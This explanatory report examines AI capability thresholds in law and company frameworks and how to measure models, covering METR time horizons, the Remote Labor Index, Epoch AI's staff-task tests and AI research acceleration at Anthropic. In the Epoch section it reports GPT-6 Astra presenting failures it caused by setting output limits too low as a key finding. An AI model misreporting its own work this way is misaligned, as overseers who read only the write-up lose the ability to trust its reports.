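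A model can have an ability even if its gain over earlier models is unclear. Mythos Preview found at least one previously unknown flaw without human help, and earlier models may already have been good at this. Epoch AI's finding concerns how much the model improved on its predecessors, while a capability threshold concerns the level it reached. So the review gives little reason to doubt that the model met OpenAI's High threshold, though it does weaken the claim that April 2026 brought a sudden change for defenders in general. Anterola and colleagues recommend tracking the two abilities separately, which seems right.

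The researchers also propose a common minimum threshold for cyberattack capability. Stronger safeguards would begin when a model completes the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, using a fixed harness and a fixed amount of computing. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would both have met this threshold. The researchers require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't trigger the safeguards, but with the statistical method they chose, a single success is enough. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. A developer could therefore stay below the threshold by testing less, unless the rule sets the number of attempts, as the researchers say it should.

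### Compute and revenue

A law has to identify the companies it covers before anyone has tested their models, so legislators have mostly relied on inputs such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one above 10^26, ten times as many. New York's RAISE Act uses revenue, requiring large frontier developers with more than $500 million a year to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers above the same revenue figure.

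These inputs determine who has to look for a danger, but the companies' frameworks still largely describe what that danger is. GovAI notes that the frameworks served as a foundation for all three laws. Anterola and colleagues point out that California penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, not for failing to meet a shared minimum. A company that words its thresholds loosely is therefore less likely to be penalized.

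The compute trigger now has a serious problem because some of the most capable models in the world fall below California's line of 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic probably remains subject to the Californian law, because "most" implies that at least one model was above the line, and one is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But some of the law's duties, such as publishing a report when a new frontier model comes out, apply model by model, so they would not cover the models below the line. The EU's lower line covers more of them, though it is unclear from Kaplan's statement how many.

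The problem will get worse if training methods keep improving. Anthropic illustrates a year of ordinary progress by supposing that algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two, and soon afterwards the requirement would also fall below the EU's threshold. A legislature could lower the number every year, but it would then cover more and more models that are unremarkable for their time.

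Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high. This undermines one of the main arguments for the trigger, that outsiders can check it, because they can do so only if the developer shares its records.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements about thresholds to 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society in autumn 2024. Some liked compute thresholds because they are easy to measure and verify. Others objected that companies can game them and that they can quickly become ineffective. But respondents widely agreed that compute alone should not be used to decide whether a system poses an unacceptable risk.

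Training compute is still useful as a first filter. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before there is a model to test, so a regulator can arrange tests in good time. The great majority of AI developers never come near 10^25 operations, and a filter spares them from having to prove that they are harmless. Wrongly flagging a harmless model also does little damage, since the model only has to undergo some tests. The EU's rule already works somewhat like this. A provider can argue that its model does not pose the risks in question despite its compute, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing them.

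A compute threshold that misses leading models needs a second criterion to catch them. Revenue is one option, and company accounts are harder to dispute than estimates of compute. But revenue is a better measure of whether a company can afford to comply than of what its models can do, and a small company can release a dangerous model before it earns anything. A short set of capability tests for any model that performs close to the leaders, whatever its compute, would be a better backstop. Regulators could also look at a developer's total computing power instead of a single training run. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

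### A checklist for a usable threshold

Respondents to the Oxford survey generally agreed that thresholds should be justified, enforceable and verifiable by outsiders, and should stay useful as the technology changes. They did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold, and some doubted that thresholds were the right tool. Their answers and the cases above suggest four requirements.

- It is observable. The threshold comes with a test that can show a system has reached it, and the rule fixes the harness, the computing budget and the number of attempts. Training compute does well here. "Substantially accelerating" does not, until someone says from what rate and by how much.
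- It is tied to a named harm. The wording should make clear who could do what with the system, and compared with what baseline. Anthropic's revised threshold for novel weapons does this. Compute and revenue don't, so they can start an inquiry but should not decide its outcome.
- Outsiders can check it. Schuett and colleagues report concern that companies may understate risks, deliberately or otherwise, to stay below a threshold. Checking a capability threshold requires access to the model. For expected harm, auditors would also need to know how often banned users get in and how often people defeat the safeguards.
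- It is revisable, under a procedure published beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework just as Astra approached the top level. Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons after concluding that many models already met it on a literal reading. Both companies had defensible reasons, but a developer that can change the threshold after seeing a result can also avoid the consequences. The old wording should therefore continue to apply to any model already in testing, and someone other than the developer should approve the new one.

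## Measuring AI on computer work

After choosing a threshold, an assessor must find out how close current systems are to it. For work on a computer, researchers compare AI with people in two main ways. They can estimate how many hours of human work a task can involve before an AI agent is more likely to fail than succeed. Or they can give agents jobs that clients or employers need done, and ask people whether the results are good enough. Both show fast progress, but their estimates of the remaining gap differ so much that an official who knew only one could badly misjudge it.

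### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people usually need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In a post with the same title, METR (2025) explained that it chose to measure task length because agents seemed to have more trouble with stringing many actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step.

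METR sets out the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. METR assembles tasks that have clear instructions and a program to score the answer. The set it used for most of 2026 contains 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest up to 30 hours.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate.
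3. An agent attempts each task several times, usually six to eight. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. METR reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

In a research note on its modelling choices, METR gives the mathematics. If *t* is the time a human expert needs for a task, the agent's chance of success is

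*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both numbers from the agent's results. Turning the formula round gives the horizon for any success rate *p*:

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

A time horizon measures difficulty, but people often misread it. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours, since agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than people. It also does not correspond to two hours of work by an experienced employee who already knows the project. METR's tasks come with the context they need, so METR compares them with what a new hire or a freelancer could do in the time. A thousand one-hour maths problems also do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

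### A worked example with GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is old by now, but its figures are convenient for showing how the curve works. METR put its 50% horizon at 137 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points fix the whole curve. At 80%, the term (1/*p* − 1) is 1/4, so

25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β), which gives β = ln 4 / ln(137/25) ≈ 0.815.

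A task that takes an expert eight hours, or 480 minutes, is about 3.5 times as long as GPT-5's 50% horizon. GPT-5's chance of completing it would therefore be 1 / (1 + 3.5^0.815), or about 26%.

For 99% success, (1/*p* − 1) is 1/99, and the formula gives 137 × (1/99)^(1/0.815) ≈ 0.49 minutes. If the curve still held at that success rate, the model with a horizon of over two hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about half a minute.

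METR does not report a 99% horizon. GPT-5's curve puts it at 29 seconds, so measuring it would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and one or two faulty tasks could change the result completely. The curve is also doubtful for very short tasks. Its formula makes success on them almost certain, but METR points out in its note that models occasionally fail at things that should be very easy. If one attempt in 200 failed for reasons unrelated to length, and the curve were otherwise unchanged, GPT-5's 99% horizon would drop to about 12 seconds. If one attempt in 100 failed this way, GPT-5 would have no 99% horizon. A regulator whose threshold requires near-perfect reliability will therefore have to test for it directly rather than infer it from a 50% horizon.

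The 50% is an average across tasks, and an AI system's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. An employer who runs a failed task again will therefore gain less than the 50% suggests, but can learn quite quickly which tasks an agent can do.

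In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and corrected or removed some of the old tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the estimate of GPT-5's time horizon from 138 minutes to 214, with a confidence interval from 117 to 480, although the model had not changed. If the horizon were at the top of that interval, GPT-5 would have a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task instead of 26%.

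### The November 2026 update

By spring 2026, METR's test suite had few tasks left that the best models failed. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. METR first estimated a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth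 a year, for models released from 2019 to early 2025.

Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). There was still some progress, as METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

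Part of the reason is that reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind the gains in mathematics and coding, is much harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits this explanation. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress might not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify.

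METR has too few judgement tasks to tell how fast models are improving at them, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects such trends to remain hard to establish. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore covers only work with checkable results, not the whole of a researcher's job. The failed evaluation designs do not show that progress on judgement has stopped.

### What the critics dispute

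Time horizons are popular because hours are easy to understand. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether an hour means the same thing at every point on the scale. METR fits its curve on the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and used the results of the 26 systems to estimate how difficulty rises with human time.

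They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. So it is much easier for an AI to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, though METR's chart shows both tenfold increases as the same size. Their version also predicted results better on tasks they had left out of the fitting.

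This matters most for older systems, whose horizons were between two and 15 minutes. Today's leading models are well past the flat stretch, but their horizons are now longer than the 30-hour tasks that were the longest Nguyen and Fithian could examine. Beyond that length, Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising steadily. If a threshold is at 200 hours and the best system is at 40, closing the remaining factor of five could take one small improvement or several large ones.

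They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their statistical model gives each system an ability rating, which they normally convert into hours. When they plotted the ratings without converting them and adjusted the scale, the result almost matched METR's chart. METR's numbers may therefore be a sound measure of general ability on these tasks even where the conversion into hours is inaccurate.

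The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* takes the objection further, arguing that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale, so nobody can say whether a new model is a "big leap" or whether progress is exponential. This is a serious problem for anyone extending a trend line to predict a date, but less so for someone checking whether a system is above or below a threshold, which only requires a scale that puts systems in the right order.

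In a note, METR examines how reliable its individual estimates are, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the example. In March 2026 this was the strongest model on the chart, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left those out, the horizon fell to seven hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on the public tasks. METR suspects the drop occurred because Opus 4.6 is very good at a few of them that involve optimising code.

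METR also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this gave the model more successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A few failures on easy tasks make the whole curve slope gently, which pushes the 50% point out to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve can stay high for longer and then drop steeply.

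METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. For that reason alone, the true horizon could often be half or twice the published figure. The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimated times fall within a factor of four. The longest times are probably too high, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. The November update is more prone to this problem than the earlier charts because most of its human times are estimates.

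METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If METR overestimated every human time by 50%, for example, every model's horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would stay the same.

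When METR moved to its larger set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger experts to the harder tasks, which could also distort the estimate.

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of a factor of two equals only 3.6 months of progress. For most policy decisions, it matters much more whether the test tasks resemble the work in question.

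Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the underlying figures as 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a horizon on METR's tasks as a horizon on office work. It is weaker evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. People extrapolated the long horizons from models' scores on other benchmarks, and 80% figures depend heavily on the choice of curve. METR also states that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones, a warning the chart's admirers have often ignored.

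### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index avoids the problem of artificial tasks by using jobs that clients have already paid someone to do. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, developed it with Scale Labs. The index contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web development. An agent gets the client's brief and input files, and human evaluators compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The agent's score, called the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which the evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

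A project that is nearly good enough gets no credit. One brief asks for a new version of a client's engagement ring, with a 3D model and realistic images in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes Claude Fable 5's ring as far better than earlier attempts but still unprofessional, because the prongs that hold the stone were not modeled carefully enough.

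When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. Better harnesses account for an unknown part of that rise. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

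The best score rose from six of the 240 projects to about 99 in thirteen months. The margin of error on 41.3% is about six percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the increase. Still, Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on nearly three projects in five, and its success rate does not translate directly into job losses. A freelancer who loses simpler projects to an AI may keep the difficult ones, and a client may accept work below the professional's standard if it costs a fiftieth as much.

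Human judges make the index slow and expensive to run, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI agent that opened the files and compared the work. The researchers adjusted the agent until it agreed with people about earlier models, which had an average automation rate of 3.3%. But it rated newer models more than twice as high as human judges did. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from the human judges, and Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 8.3%.

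One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests how this can happen. The task was to produce a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are still poor at operating that kind of software. The automated judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help track progress, but an assessor who used it to measure a gap would have greatly underestimated the gap.

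### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI tests models on its own employees' work because it grew dissatisfied with benchmarks such as OpenAI's GDPval, which experts had built at great expense from realistic job tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after the benchmark's release, while the economic effects of AI remained small. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own job, and the models failed every task.

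The organisation expanded this into a regular test. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Each task has a rubric, a list of the requirements a human employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch AI would be content to hand the task over.

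*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the task requirements on average. No model finished any task to the required standard. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement or learning a style from examples. For example, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even when given many samples of Epoch AI's graphics.

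GPT-6 Astra made a more worrying mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, which could easily have misled a supervisor who read only the write-up.

A single unmet requirement can make a whole piece of work unusable, and the requirements that the models met may have been the easier ones, so 65% does not mean that they are nearly two-thirds of the way to automation. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each with the same probability, independently of the others. At 65% per requirement, it meets all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. At 95%, it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. Models can therefore go a long time without doing any task well enough, then soon afterwards do many of them well enough.

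The newer models in Hong's November test also fell short of the employee standard. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

This is good evidence that the best models could not take over jobs like these at the time. It is less useful for estimating how much of each job they could take over. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. Removing the task makes sense if the aim is to find out what AI still cannot do, but the score then leaves out some of the work AI has already taken on. The standard is also demanding. Editors send back human staff's drafts too, and most employers would not expect every first draft to be perfect.

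Eleven tasks from one small research organisation cannot represent a whole economy. *Agents' Last Exam* is one of the few benchmarks that aim for broader coverage. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise it and GDPval for choosing fields by share of national output or from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. They argue that AI's effects will be concentrated in a few valuable fields, because many tasks are not worth the price of the best models. Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, biology and finance, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

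That choice makes sense for investors or anyone watching what the most advanced models can do. A labour ministry needs the broader selection that Kan and colleagues reject, because it is responsible for estate agents and civil servants as well as chip designers, and because models too expensive for ordinary office work today may be cheap in a year or two.

### Why the two approaches give different gaps

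GPT-6 Astra has results from all three tests. It can finish software tasks that take a person about a week. It matched the professional on about 21% of freelance projects. It met 65% of Epoch AI's requirements but completed none of the tasks to the required standard. These results are compatible because the tests use different tasks and define success differently.

A program can check the answers to METR's original tasks, and developers can train models on huge numbers of similar problems. A freelance animation, by contrast, has to satisfy a person. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is checked automatically. For example, a colleague might refuse to add code to a project even though it passes every test. Missing context adds to the difference, because METR gives the agent the information it needs, whereas Epoch AI expects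 the agent to find it.

The link between a task's length and its difficulty for AI also does not hold outside software. The Center for AI Safety compared agents' success rates with the time professionals had spent on each project, and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The models failed at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, but finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

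A time horizon is meaningless for an agent that succeeds at 41% of projects whatever their length, because there is no length at which it succeeds at 50%. In METR's formula, β is then close to zero and 1/β is very large, so tiny changes in the data move the calculated horizon from seconds to centuries. This is why the Center for AI Safety still reports the automation rate.

An assessor should therefore use the test that most resembles the threshold. For a labour ministry concerned with remote work, that is the Remote Labor Index, ideally with more projects from the occupations the ministry is worried about. A time horizon is more useful for thresholds about long, checkable technical work, such as Sarma and colleagues' proposed milestone of an AI system that completes several-week software projects on its own.

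If "several" means three weeks, the milestone is 120 working hours. If 50% success is enough, GPT-6 Astra, with a horizon of about 40 hours, was short by a factor of three in November. If officials want 80% success, they also need to know how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR found that using a single slope for all models best predicted results on unseen tasks, so GPT-5's slope is a reasonable stand-in. On that slope, the 80% horizon is between a fifth and a sixth of the 50% horizon, which gives Astra about seven hours and leaves it short of the milestone by a factor of about 16.

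## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

AI that can do AI research gets special attention because it could close every other gap sooner. If officials want 80% success, GPT-6 Astra is short of the several-week software milestone by a factor of about 16. Closing that gap would take four doublings, or a little over 14 months at the recent rate of one every 3.6 months. If AI doubled the pace of progress again, closing it would take about seven months, but a government would still need as long as before to pass a law or set up an inspectorate. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

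The quantity that matters here is AI research acceleration, meaning how much faster AI capabilities improve because AI does part of the research. It is hard to measure, so people often quote easier measures, such as the share of code that AI writes, the share of research tasks it completes unaided, or how much it speeds up individual researchers. Any of these can be large while overall progress speeds up only a little.

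### From a share of the work to the pace of progress

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster but does nothing for the rest. The first part now takes nine days and the second still takes ten. The team finishes in 19 days, about 5.3 times as fast, and spends more than half of that time on the tenth of the work that AI cannot speed up. In general, if a fraction *f* of the work becomes *k* times faster,

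speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Even if AI did its 90% instantly, the project would take ten days.

If researchers' labour became 5.3 times as productive, progress in AI would speed up by less than 5.3 times, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments are equally important. In this model, if labour becomes *L* times as productive while computing power grows as usual, better algorithms arrive √*L* times as fast, which is about 2.3 times as fast when *L* is 5.3.

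Developers also improve their models by training them with more computing power each year, and AI does not speed up that part in this example. Cotra's figures imply that better algorithms normally account for half to two-thirds of progress. If progress from algorithms becomes 2.3 times as fast and the rest does not change, overall progress becomes 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast.

The share of code that AI writes is a weaker guide to the speedup than the share of work it does, because researchers also read, plan experiments, wait for results and argue about what they mean. The table repeats the calculation for a team that used to spend only half its time coding and whose AI now writes 90% of the code ten times faster.

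| | AI speeds up 90% of all work | AI speeds up 90% of coding, and coding is half the work |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' speed-up | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Speed-up of overall progress | 1.6 to 1.9 | 1.15 to 1.2 |

A company could therefore truthfully announce that AI writes 90% of its code while its models improve only 15% to 20% faster than before.

### Code written and tasks completed

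According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions that month. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. METR estimates that the company's overall progress is about twice as fast as before, so probably most of the extra code is worth little and other parts of the work now hold the researchers back.

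In a July note, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) tried to estimate how much AI speeds up research from the increase in code, which Anthropic's published figure then put at eightfold. He considers how researchers would divide their time. They would write far more than eight times as much code if AI made coding much faster and extra code were also very valuable, and less than that if neither were true. So either coding has become at least 23 times faster but researchers have limited use for more code and spend the time they save on other work, or coding has sped up by much less but extra code is valuable enough for them to keep writing it. Kwa concludes that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

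This is a clever use of a poor statistic, but it assumes that a line of code is still worth about as much as before. If agents write longer programs than people do for the same task, some of the eightfold increase is padding and the conclusion is weaker.

Anthropic has also tried to measure who directs the work. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate is more relevant to the threshold than a count of code. But it relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, which will be wrong about who led a project if they are wrong about which decisions were important.

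OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the share of tasks that its agents complete without help. It estimates that for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that success varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a trained model.

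The average success rate depends on which tasks researchers hand over. If they delegated these two kinds of task equally often, the agents would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring grew to three-quarters of delegated tasks, the success rate would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers who trust an agent more may also give it harder work, which would lower the rate. The doubling since March is large enough that the agents have almost certainly improved, but it is hard to tell by how much.

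Even at face value, 46% implies a modest speed-up. If researchers handed all their work to AI and 46% of it then took none of their time, they would be 1.85 times as fast. Checking the results would reduce that speed-up, while partial help with the other tasks would increase it.

Spending is indirect evidence that researchers find the agents useful. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. But OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so these figures are weaker evidence than the same bill at another company.

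### Faster researchers

The natural way to measure how much AI speeds up researchers is to compare people who are allowed to use it with people who are not. METR did this with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025 and found that AI made them about 20% slower. It began a larger trial with newer tools that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) concludes that the results were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who expected AI to help them most were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would tend to underestimate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

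METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. In this pilot, published on 30 November, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

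Anthropic released the two models only about four months apart, so that is a big gain. But it is a gain over another model, and the pilot did not measure how much faster people are with Fable 5 than with no AI. Making a program run faster is also the kind of work AI does best, because anyone can check the result by timing the program. The pilot's method is more valuable than its number. METR could run the same comparison for each new generation and multiply the results to get a running total, provided the tasks stayed comparable.

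*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) came closer to testing judgement. In its eight open-ended AI research tasks, a person or a model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran them. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Model efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

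That result is good evidence against the claim that models can only carry out other people's ideas. It also matters for the computing limit, because a team that needs less than half as much computing power for each finding can do more with the same chips. However, each task came with a research question, so the result only shows how well models choose experiments to answer a given question. It doesn't show how well they decide which questions are worth asking, which is also an important part of research judgement.

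The largest estimates of the speed-up come from people's own reports. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, which METR (2026) describes with some scepticism, the median respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview, and Cotra mentions informal reports of about a twelvefold gain with the company's internal models. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it. These details matter because someone who finishes a chart in five minutes instead of an hour may report a twelvefold gain, even if nobody would have made the chart without AI.

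In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and noted that its own research had found such answers poorly calibrated.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They interviewed around 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly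 to analyse the data.

Their access was unusually good but limited. They saw results for unreleased Anthropic models, but Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they could not freely examine the models or the company's internal systems.

METR's published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's best scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

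The interval covers statistical noise but not the choices METR made in its analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

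METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one.

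Readers cannot check most of this reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what they covered.

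### How Anthropic declared its threshold met

According to Cotra's summary of Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI automating research caused the doubling, rather than, for instance, more computing power.

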